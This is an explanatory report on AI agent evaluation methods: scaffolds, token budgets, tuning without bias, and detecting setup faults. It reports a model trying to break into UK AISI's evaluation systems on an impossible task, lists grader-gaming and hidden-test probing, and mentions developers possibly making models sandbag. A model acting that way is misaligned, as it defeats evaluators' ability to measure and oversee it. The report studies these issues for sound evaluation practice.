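Scores near the top of a scale have less room to vary, but this doesn't fully explain the narrowing. The best scaffold more than doubled the odds of success for the two older models but raised them by only about 27% for the newer ones. A simpler explanation may be that developers had abandoned the worst scaffolds by the time of Opus 4.5. The scores also come from different teams, and the last range combines two models.

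The evidence from newer models is mixed. Starace found the largest difference for Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model in the study, at Level 2. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. With a success threshold of 0.8, stronger models' scores varied much less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.73). When only full credit counted as success, the correlation was +0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with just ten models.

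Strict grading may explain some of this, because a scaffold can affect whether an agent completes the last detail of a task. On Koc and colleagues' restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 828 of 846 attempts, but 518 attempts failed only because the agent didn't name all the required sources. A scaffold that prompted the model to cite its files could raise that score a lot without making the model better at choosing a restaurant.

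How much a score changes probably depends most on the quality of the weaker scaffold. METR compared Claude Code and Codex with scaffolds it had refined over years, and for each model it used the one that seemed to suit that model better, so its baselines were good. If METR had paired Opus 4.5 with Triframe and GPT-5 with ReAct, Claude Code and Codex would probably have looked better by comparison. Starace's baseline was an untuned agent with different tools, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's was a single scaffold meant to work across several benchmarks.

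Small samples can exaggerate the differences too. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports swings of up to 27 points on customer-service tasks, with ReAct the worst of four scaffolds for all three models. But each score is based on 15 tasks, so a 27-point swing is a difference of only four tasks. The ReAct agent comes from the benchmark's own software, not Inspect's react(), so the result isn't direct evidence about the agent CAISI runs.

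These results suggest that if an evaluator has a well-maintained scaffold that has already worked with similar models, switching to another good scaffold would usually change a score by less than ten points. They are much less reassuring about a new kind of model, as o1-preview was when it did badly on METR's standard agent.

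## How much does a score change when the same agent may spend more tokens?

Depending on the tasks, a larger token budget can raise a score as much as changing the scaffold can, or hardly raise it at all. The same model in the same scaffold can score much higher on hacking tasks with 50 million tokens than with 2 million, so a description of an agent is incomplete without its token budget.

### Why the longest tasks fail first

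The scaffold resends the conversation on each turn, and the conversation keeps getting longer, so the total tokens an agent processes grow faster than the number of turns. The hypothetical agent described earlier, which processed about 10 million tokens in 100 turns, would process about 40 million in 200. Compaction slows this growth, but long tasks still take more turns. A fixed token budget therefore tends to stop the agent partway through the longest tasks while still allowing a full attempt at short ones.

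The simulated network attack "The Last Ones" is an extreme case. None of the models that UK AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who allowed only 10 million might have concluded that none of them could complete it.

In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular published a study of how much such limits affect scores. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each group tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. Both groups set limits far above the usual ones. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, with a similar method.

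Success rates kept rising as token budgets grew, and they rose more for newer models. For about 8% of UK AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Until late 2025, extra tokens rarely changed results, because most models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes.

Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or a little over 5 points for each. At that rate, gaining another 5 points would require raising the budget from 50 million to 100 million tokens.

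The study can't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. But UK AISI used the same type of scaffold for all its models, so the newer models probably make better use of a long run.

### Gains by subject

McFadyen and colleagues' *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* extended the test beyond hacking. The study covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, including earlier data on two sets of hacking tasks. The main experiment ran six models on the other five benchmarks, all with one ReAct-style scaffold in Inspect. It made three simple changes to the usual set-up:

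- a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt
- compaction
- up to 999 submissions per attempt

Each model made ten attempts at each task. In five attempts, the scaffold told the model whether each submission was correct (or gave a partial score on the medical benchmark), and in the other five, the scaffold only confirmed that it had saved the answer.

These are the average gains from raising the budget from the top of its usual range to the study's limit. We added the last column, which divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, because some budgets were raised much more than others.

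| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench (tasks in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
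| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores rose little, mainly because the token budget grew by only about a third. All six models were still improving at the new limit, as were all ten models on UK AISI's capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens. HealthBench is the clear exception, as its scores hardly changed with a budget more than 600 times larger.

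UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two programming benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. This is consistent with the table because the usual budgets already extend beyond 1 million tokens, and most of the gain comes within the range that evaluators already use.

UK AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. The HealthBench results fit this explanation, since the models had no tools. However, the models gained a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, where they also had no tools.

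Some of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam probably comes from extra guesses. The gain was 15.5 points when the scaffold told the model whether each answer was correct and 8.3 when it didn't. Even without that feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a user would have to decide which answer to believe. McFadyen and colleagues found that counting only the first or last submission lowered the success rate on most benchmarks. The FrontierMath result is also limited, because it comes from only 12 problems.

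METR's results also suggest that software tasks often don't need the largest token budgets. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million, which is consistent with its later rerun of Claude Opus 4.5. Both models are from late 2025, and most of the tasks take a person less than a day, so the result may not hold for longer projects. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

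### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens to spend on a task can use them all on one attempt or run ten attempts with 1 million each. A long attempt gives the agent time to explore and fix mistakes. Several short ones let it start over, which helps if it tends to commit early to a bad approach.

McFadyen and colleagues compared these choices with the same total budget. Ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where success meant scoring above a set threshold. They added only 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. A task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts solved it, so these gains again depend on someone being able to recognise the right answer.

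Short attempts don't help if none of them has enough tokens to make progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the threshold was about 219,000. The newest models gained least from multiple attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench.

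Very long attempts eventually lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens on tasks where solutions can keep improving, and rated the solutions on an Elo scale like CAISI's. Keeping the best of several independent attempts gains exactly 400 points (odds of ten to one) for every tenfold increase in budget. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, all equally good on average, the best of the eleven comes from the first side ten times out of eleven. By the largest budgets, every agent gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase from continuing a single session, so fresh starts had become the better use of extra tokens.

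### The effect on trends

UK AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks, as METR does for software tasks, but mostly reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. UK AISI accepts that this limit understates what models can do, but keeps it to compare results over time. Using this limit, it estimated in February 2026 that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

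In July, UK AISI reported that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% time horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. The trend in time horizons among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents...* puts the doubling time at 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. Both are much shorter than the earlier estimate of 4.7 months, probably because the newer estimate covers a later period with several unusually strong models.

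The steeper trend and the sevenfold gain at the frontier are largely the same finding. If time horizons double every 80 days with the small budget and every 50 days with the large one, they grow about 24-fold and 158-fold in a year, a nearly sevenfold difference. This matches today's sevenfold gain if the larger budget made little difference to the best models of a year ago.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. When UK AISI described its hacking tasks earlier in the year, the longest took a person 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless UK AISI has since added longer tasks. It also warned that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons. The direction of the change is more believable than its size, since the newer models also gained more from extra tokens in the March study.

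UK AISI has also estimated how many tokens a task needs. It took the cheapest successful run by any agent on each of 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, and compared the tokens with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens needed = *k* × (human time)ᵃ, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens at *a* = 1.0 and about five times as many at *a* = 0.7. Token costs can therefore rise without AI becoming less cost-effective compared with human labor. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) makes this point by separating two reasons for rising costs. Models are taking on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, and they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task.

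The formula also allows a rough estimate, which UK AISI doesn't make, of how much longer an agent's tasks could be with a larger budget. If tokens were the only limit, multiplying the budget by 20 would multiply the length of the longest feasible task by 20^(1/*a*). That is 20 at *a* = 1.0 and about 70 at *a* = 0.7, but the observed gain was only about sevenfold.

One reason is presumably that models also fail at long tasks for reasons other than token limits, such as lacking a skill or making a mistake they can't undo. Another is that the formula describes the successful run that uses the fewest tokens, and an 80% success rate takes more than that. The true exponent may also be higher. In UK AISI's own examples, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. A thousandfold increase in tokens for a task 60 times as long implies an exponent of about 1.7, and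 a twentyfold increase in budget would then allow tasks only about six times as long. The examples are too rough to establish the exponent, but they fit the observed gain better than the published exponent does.

An evaluator also can't use the formula to choose a budget for a single task, because human time is a poor guide to how many tokens one task will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared the tokens that agents used on 500 programming tasks with experts' estimates of how long a person would need. The correlation was weak (a Kendall coefficient of 0.32), and about 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. Most of the 500 tasks are fairly short, and the overall relationship should be clearer when lengths range from minutes to days.

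### Are equal budgets fair?

The same token limit restricts some models more than others. CAISI's weighted tokens account for the cost of rereading, but not for how many tokens a model needs to do a task. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark for designing the layout of analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra averaged 11.2 million tokens per task and scored 0.75, while GLM-5.3 averaged 34.5 million and scored 0.48. A limit of 12 million tokens would probably have cut off most of GLM-5.3's runs and widened the gap.

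Whether that would be unfair depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If GLM-5.3's tokens cost a fifth as much as Astra's, it would be the cheaper model to run despite using three times as many. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could do with $100 should therefore limit spending instead of tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) did this in a test of security agents, using Inspect's ReAct agent with a cost limit. But prices change, so a score for $100 of work this year isn't comparable with one from last year.

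An equal token budget is sometimes unfair. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max through an OpenAI interface that couldn't return several candidate replies to one request, so METR's scaffold used more tokens for each action. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens, twice GPT-5's budget. With equal budgets, the newer model would have had fewer actions than GPT-5.

Poor use of a budget can also be a weakness of the model itself. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn their abilities into reusable tools that take little compute to run. Some agents did substantially better when the experimenters stopped enforcing the limit. But in 39 of the 60 original runs, the agent stopped on its own, and one agent submitted a partial file with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. More tokens wouldn't have helped that agent, although a better prompt might have.

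To compare generations of models, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every model at the same token budgets, across a wide range that includes large ones. Differences in how fast models use tokens matter little if every model stops improving before it reaches the limit. The choice of budget matters most when some models are still improving at the limit.

### Reporting a curve

UK AISI wants evaluators to report a capability curve, which shows how a model's score changes as its budget grows. In a 2026 talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown makes a similar proposal for benchmarks and developers' safety frameworks. If the curve is flat at the largest budgets tested, a larger budget probably wouldn't help in that set-up, but if it is still rising, the final score is only a lower bound. In a review of ways to measure capability, METR (2026) considers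 a single score adequate when the curve levels off early, but not when it keeps rising.

Few published results give enough information to tell which case applies. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources that reported results on their benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

An evaluator who has run every attempt to the largest token budget can plot scores at smaller budgets for almost no extra cost, by counting how many attempts had succeeded by 1 million tokens, 2 million and so on. But an agent told it has 32 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 2 million. In METR's curves, some models' scores jump near the end because the scaffold reminds them to submit when their tokens are running out. With a smaller budget the reminder would have come earlier, so the curve understates how well these agents do at small budgets. METR recommends telling agents their budget, and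 separate runs at each budget are then more accurate than a curve taken from the longest runs, but they cost more.

Runs with the highest token limits cost the most. UK AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford that, but some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens, and testing more models, scaffolds or prompts multiplies the cost.

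Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish anything, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong failed runs. The budget at the lowest point is the cheapest way to get a success. An evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities may need to test larger budgets, because an attacker with a valuable target might pay more than the minimum.

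UK AISI has also released a tool that stops repeating tasks once the estimated score is precise enough. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that the tool avoided between 57% and 97% of planned runs in tests on public benchmarks without affecting the estimates. The benchmarks named are question-and-answer and writing tests, which take little compute to repeat. An evaluator who planned only five long attempts per task has fewer to skip, although skipping each one saves more compute. UK AISI is also trying to predict scores at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones, but a small-budget run contains no direct evidence about the tasks that an agent solves only after 10 million tokens.

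## How do evaluators tune an agent to a model without biasing the result?

Evaluators tune an agent on one set of tasks, stop changing it, and then score it on tasks it wasn't tuned on. A score from the tuning tasks will usually be too high, because the evaluator picked the version of the agent that happened to do best on them. Separate tasks remove that error, but a comparison between models can still be unfair if evaluators spent much longer tuning the agent for one model than for another.

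### The case for tuning

Suppose a scaffold's editing tool expects a whole file, but the model learned in training to send only the changed lines. The tool may reject every edit, and the agent will fail any task that needs one. Because these failures come from the mismatch between the model and the tool, they are weak evidence about whether the model can fix bugs. A scaffold mismatch also seems to have held back o1-preview, which did badly until METR reworked the agent.

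The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tune a model even when they want to measure its typical performance rather than its best, but in a way that reflects how people would really use it. An evaluation of a programming assistant for ordinary customers, for instance, shouldn't rely on a scaffold that took specialists a month to build. UK AISI applies similar reasoning to attackers, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. A lone criminal might use a public scaffold with few changes, while a government could pay a team to build a better one.

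Evaluators can also fit an agent too closely to the tuning tasks. If an evaluator notices that most of these tasks involve the same kind of security flaw and tells the agent to look for it first, the agent's score will rise on those tasks but may not rise on any others.

### From a first run to a frozen agent

UK AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". Its Science of Evaluations team spent two months standardising how the institute's researchers do it, and wrote a checklist. Researchers should establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep information about the test tasks out of the tuning. They should also report changes that didn't help, so colleagues don't repeat them.

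The Network's guidance and METR's 2024 guidelines recommend a similar order of work. For a set of 100 hacking tasks, it might go like this:

1. The evaluator sets aside the final tasks before running anything.
2. The evaluator runs a standard agent on about four of the other tasks, as a pilot.
3. The evaluator reads the transcripts. Suppose three runs failed, two of them because the model typed its commands into its reply and never called the shell.
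4. The evaluator fixes the obvious failures, here by adding an example of a correct tool call to the prompt.
5. The evaluator tries different prompts, tools and settings on the tuning tasks, and records each change, the reason for it and its effect.
6. The evaluator chooses one version and freezes it, including the token budget and the software versions.
7. The evaluator runs the frozen agent on the final tasks and reports the score, even if it is disappointing.

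The last step is hard to stick to. An evaluator who sees a surprisingly low score will want to know what went wrong, and may well find a fault. But if the evaluator then improves the prompt and reruns the final tasks, those tasks become tuning tasks. Preregistration makes this less tempting. The Network considers it best practice for evaluators to write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft report of the results, before they start work with the model. They can decide then which faults would justify a rerun.

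A set of final tasks also becomes less reliable with reuse. If an evaluator reads one model's transcripts from the final tasks and uses what they learn to improve the scaffold for the next model, they have partly tuned the next model's agent to those tasks. This gives the newer model an advantage, even though the evaluator followed the rules for both.

UK AISI acknowledges that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks, so evaluators can't tune an agent once and reuse the result. A prompt that helped last year's model may not help this year's.

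### Which failures should an evaluator fix?

METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by whether further work could easily remove them. The aim is to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of improvement, without doing all of that work. METR gives three reasons for including such improvements. Someone could steal the model and train it further. Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools that the evaluator didn't think of. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the evaluator's tasks while keeping most of its underlying ability.

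| Type of failure | Examples | On the tuning tasks | On the final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: unrelated to ability, with a simple fix that would work on almost any task | Refusing, using the wrong format, waiting for approval that will never come | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, correct the mistake and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | Misunderstanding a technical concept, forgetting the goal | Make a good-faith attempt to fix | Leave as a failure |
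| Trade-off: the fix is easy for this task but could do harm on others | Checking each step so carefully that the budget runs out | Fix in a reasonable way, or decide to treat as spurious | Leave as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to treat it as spurious |

An attentive person without expert knowledge should be able to spot and correct a spurious habit, and the habit should keep recurring in the same direction. For example, a line in the prompt may be enough to fix an agent that always assumes tasks are easier than they are. But if an agent sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens it will need, METR counts that as a real failure.

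Tuning can stop when the evaluator has fixed all the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, it can stop once the evaluator has dealt with the five most important. METR then asks the evaluator to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically. Another team can later test that declaration by trying to improve the agent.

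The rule for the final tasks probably pushes scores up. Suppose an agent solves 20 of 40 final tasks, and the evaluator judges six of the failures to be spurious. Counting those six as successes raises the score from 50% to 65%. But the agent might have failed some of them anyway, and if it would have solved only half, the right score is 57.5%. Rerunning the six tasks avoids guessing how many it would have solved, but it still gives some failed runs a second chance without rerunning lucky successes.

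An error in that direction is safer for an inability claim, but in a comparison it favours whichever model's failures the evaluator reads more generously. METR's guidelines partly guard against this by having evaluators write an explanation of every failed run, which an outsider can check against the transcript. The guidelines also list a much higher score on the tuning tasks than on the final ones as a warning sign of overfitting, and a final score that drops after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs as a warning sign that someone is trying to make the model look weak.

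METR called these rules informed guesses when it published them, and it had not yet run a full evaluation with them or tested whether the categories hold up. It still fixes "spurious failures" before measuring time horizons.

### Why the best of ten scaffolds looks better than it is

Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on the same 40 tasks, and each of them has a true success rate of 50%. If every attempt is like an independent coin toss, the standard deviation of each scaffold's score is

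√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 7.9 percentage points.

The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best scaffold will score about

50 + 1.54 × 7.9 ≈ 62%.

The winning scaffold is no better than the other nine, and on 40 new tasks it would again be expected to score 50%. This is selection bias. It grows with the number of scaffolds and shrinks with the number of tasks. These are the average best scores when every scaffold's true rate is 50%:

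| Scaffolds tried | 40 tasks | 160 tasks | 640 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 52% | 51% |
| 4 | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| 50 | 68% | 59% | 54% |

The bias is usually smaller in practice, because luck hardly affects the results on very easy or very hard tasks. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always solved roughly a third and never solved roughly another third. If every scaffold did the same on the 40 tasks and had a 50% chance of solving each of the rest, the best of ten scaffolds would score about 57%.

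Different prompts count as different scaffolds here. An evaluator who tries five prompts in each of ten scaffolds has 50 chances to get a high score by luck, although closely related versions will tend to have similar luck.

When scaffolds differ in quality, a small tuning set can also lead the evaluator to choose a weaker one. Suppose ten scaffolds' true success rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each scaffold's chance of success on every task equals its true rate. On 40 tasks, the highest score would average about 64%, but the scaffold that earned it would have a true rate of only about 54%. The best of the ten would have a true rate of nearly 58%, so the evaluator would often have chosen the wrong one. A separate final test would give an unbiased estimate of the 54%, but it wouldn't recover the lost 4 points. More tuning tasks, or more runs of each, would improve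 the choice. With 160 tasks, the chosen scaffold's true rate would average 56%.

### How many tasks to hold back

The Network's members completed their first best-practice guidance in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under that guidance, evaluators grade every model the same way but can vary prompts and settings depending on their aim. An evaluator testing whether one prompt works better for a particular model should hold the prompts and settings constant, while one measuring what a model can do should look for conditions that suit that model.

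As a starting point, the Network recommends splitting the tasks into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves
- a tuning set of 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of 20–30%, for the final score only

The Network calls tuning on the same data as the final test "one of the most common and consequential mistakes in capability elicitation".

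These percentages suit a large question-and-answer test better than a typical set of agent tasks. With 100 tasks, an evaluator might use 4 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 24 for the final score. If the agent solves half of the final 24, the 95% confidence interval extends about 20 percentage points either side. Using 24 tasks for tuning and 72 for the final score would narrow it to about 12 points either side, but would make the choice of scaffold less reliable. METR takes roughly this approach, using a small development set and a larger final one. The Network notes that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more.

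Evaluators can avoid another source of bias by keeping related tasks in the same set. If two hacking tasks depend on the same flaw, and one is used for tuning and the other for the final test, the test partly measures how well the evaluator prepared the agent for that flaw.

Although the guidance formally excludes evaluations of agents, the data split applies to them too, because selection bias works the same way whether the evaluator is choosing a prompt or a scaffold. For scaffold design, the Network refers readers to METR's example protocol for agent evaluations and NIST AI 800-2, among other sources.

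NIST AI 800-2 is a draft guide to automated benchmarks that CAISI released in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its recommendations as voluntary and covering both language models and agent systems. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, lists the draft's principles for designing an evaluation as comparability, external validity (how well the test reflects real use), cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's term for elicitation. The Network adopted the first three as its own principles and gave elicitation a separate section, with more specific advice for outside evaluators. The NIST draft has the wider scope, but an evaluator tuning an agent will probably also want the Network's instructions on splitting data.

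The Princeton researchers want the final version to put more weight on reliability. They ran each task five times and found that the same agent often got different results under identical conditions. They are mainly concerned with whether people can depend on an agent, but repeated runs also make it easier to choose a scaffold. In the coin-toss example with 40 tasks, running each task five times would lower the average best score from 62% to about 55%.

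NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026. The comment period ended on 31 March, and the Network was still citing the draft in July. NIST's list of the centre's news doesn't include a final version either, but the list is incomplete, so this is weak evidence. The centre has meanwhile produced another draft, on studies of how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives that draft the number SP 2400-801 instead of one in the "AI 800" series, so a final AI 800-2 might also appear under a new number.

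### How much can simple changes add?

In experiments from June 2026, a few general changes to the prompt and scaffold roughly doubled an agent's score. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a prompt that made a smaller model produce poems a hidden judge would like. It could see the judge's scores for a limited number of sample poems and had to work out the judge's preferences from those scores. With the ordinary scaffold and a limit of 10,000 scores, the agent tended to stop long before reaching the limit.

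One change was to encourage the agent by telling it that the judge's preferences were learnable and that a prompt with a near-perfect score existed. Another was a handoff, in which the scaffold replaced the agent, whenever it submitted an answer, with a fresh copy that had the saved prompt, a summary and the earlier results. The doubling came from combining handoffs with a prompt that included the encouragement and some general advice on searching for better answers.

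Forcing the agent to continue worked much less well. When the scaffold didn't let the agent finish until it had used 95% of its scores, the agent used large batches of them near the end just to reach the target. When the scaffold repeatedly prompted the agent to work harder, the agent claimed in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of useful ideas, with more than half of its scores left on average. A more elaborate scaffold, in which a manager assigned work to subagents, didn't help.

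The result is a good reason to doubt an untuned score, but it doesn't mean that standard agents generally reach only half of what a model can do, because all the tasks were of one unusual kind. The researchers compared their methods on the same five judges throughout, so selection may have inflated the gain a little, although the combined changes helped with every judge. Part of the improvement came from using more tokens. With a limit of 1,000 scores, the scaffolds that regularly cleared the agent's context used about 2.4 times as many tokens as the new prompt alone.

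The encouraging prompt also included a useful fact, that the hacking exercise had a solution. An evaluator can truthfully say this about an exercise, but an attacker often can't know it about a real target. A score obtained with that prompt might therefore overstate what the agent would do outside the test.

The prompt's effect depended on the model. With a limit of 1,000 scores, telling GPT-5.5 that the task was learnable raised its normalised result from 0.133 to 0.412, a bigger improvement than Opus 4.6 got. An evaluator who had tuned the prompt only on Opus 4.6 might have decided that this statement wasn't worth the extra tokens, and so missed most of what GPT-5.5 could do.

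### Giving each model a fair amount of tuning

Held-out tasks stop luck from inflating a score, but a model that gets more tuning still tends to have a better scaffold. An evaluator comparing models therefore has to decide what to keep equal across them.

Tuning effort is easiest to count in staff time. METR spent four days on o1-preview and one workday on each of several Chinese models, but even equal time wouldn't have made the comparison entirely fair. Staff who have tested a company's models for years know how those models tend to behave. When staff test a new company's first model, they may spend the whole day on a problem with its tool calls.

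Evaluators can also give every model the same number of trials. They could test each model with the same four scaffolds and five prompts, choose its best combination on the tuning tasks, and score that combination on the final ones. An outsider can easily check and repeat this, but it can be expensive. Testing all 20 combinations on 30 tuning tasks takes 600 runs per model, or about $6,000 at the $10 a run that UK AISI paid for attempts with a 50-million-token limit. It's also possible that none of the combinations will suit an unusual model.

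Evaluators can partly automate the search by having a language model rewrite the prompts, which the Network accepts as an alternative to rewriting them by hand. Each model under test can then get the same number of rewrites. A model from outside the comparison would be a sensible choice for the rewriting, since a model under test might write prompts that work better for itself than for the others.

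Developers can help too, because they usually know which settings and prompts work best with their models. For instance, CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt when it tested GLM-5.2 on maths. To keep such help fair, an evaluator could invite every developer to suggest a prompt or scaffold by the same date, try the suggestions on the tuning tasks, and keep the final tasks secret. Even then, a developer has a reason to help if it wants to top a ranking, but a reason not to try very hard if a high score on a hacking test would force it to add costly safeguards. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore need to do their own tuning as well.

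Under METR's rule for when to stop tuning, the evaluator works on each model until the main causes of failure have been dealt with, whether that takes a day or a week, so some models may get more effort than others. This seems right for a claim that a model can't do something, because that claim depends on whether the evaluator tried hard enough with that particular model. It is riskier for a ranking, because the evaluator has to judge when each model has been tuned enough.

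When ranking models, it helps to run both the standard agent and the tuned one on the final tasks and publish both scores. Suppose one model scores 48% with the standard agent and 52% after tuning, while another goes from 40% to 55%. Tuning reverses their order, which a report with only one set of scores would hide. The Network also asks evaluators to keep a record of the settings they tried and rejected. With that record, a reader could check whether the second model's 15-point gain took 20 trials, as many as the first model had, or 200.

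## How do evaluators tell whether a score reflects the model or a fault in the setup?

Evaluators mostly identify setup faults by searching the transcripts, because a faulty run and an ordinary one can get the same score. Some faults make an agent fail tasks it could have done, and others let it pass tasks without doing the intended work.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Typical signs in the transcript |
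|---|---|---|
| Missing or broken tool | Too low | Errors such as "command not found", or results that stop halfway |
| Wrong format | Too low | Commands that the model types in its reply but never runs |
| Refusal | Too low | Apologies, or policy warnings from the model's provider |
| Timeout | Too low | A long command that never returns a result |
| Giving up early | Too low | A claim that the task is impossible, with much of the budget left |
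| Answer online or left in the sandbox | Too high | A success after suspiciously few steps |
| Gap in the scoring code | Too high | Work that satisfies the grader but doesn't do the job |
| Hidden tests revealed by repeated submissions | Too high | Submissions that seem designed to extract information |

A fault that makes a task unsolvable can also lead a model to cheat. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking task that staff had accidentally made impossible. The model under test tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, and this set off a security alert. It didn't get in, but a less secure system might have recorded a success on the impossible task.

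### Refusals and other faults in 6,390 transcripts

In 2025 UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 private capture-the-flag tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times. AISI labelled the models by developer (A or B) and order of release. The models all ran in a ReAct agent with a shell, a Python tool, two tools for taking apart compiled programs, and a submit tool. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled its context window or used 2.5 million tokens. There was no limit on wrong submissions.

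The researchers first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks. They then counted messages and tool calls in all the transcripts, searched for specific phrases, and had a language model check individual messages from a few tasks.

| Fault | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Outright refusal | About 30% of transcripts for model B4 and 10% for B5 |
| Policy warning from the developer | 31% of transcripts for B5 |
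| Soft refusal, such as declaring the task unsolvable or asking the user for help | 20–60% of messages from B1, B2 and B3 on ten unsolved tasks |
| Reply without a tool call | More than a quarter of replies from B1, B2 and B3 |
| Reasoning mode hardly used, although set to "high" | Both of developer A's reasoning models |
| Tool call that the scaffold couldn't read | Negligible |

B4's refusals were discovered because about 30% of its transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In those transcripts, 95% of the model's messages were versions of the same apology, usually sent through the submit tool. The scaffold treated each submitted apology as a wrong flag and returned a message saying so, and the model apologised again. B4 called the submit tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

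UK AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether B4 could solve the tasks it hadn't attempted. How much refusals lower the score depends on how they are spread across tasks. UK AISI's main measure was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. If a model solves every task 20% of the time when it tries, it will solve about 89% of them at least once. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, that falls to 78%. If it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it falls to 62%.

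No single check found everything. The language model found almost no refusals by B5 in the messages it read, but the phrase search found them in a tenth of B5's transcripts. The language-model check was also fairly expensive, at about £30 to search 90 failed transcripts for one kind of statement. Searching all 6,390 would have cost up to about £2,100 for each kind.

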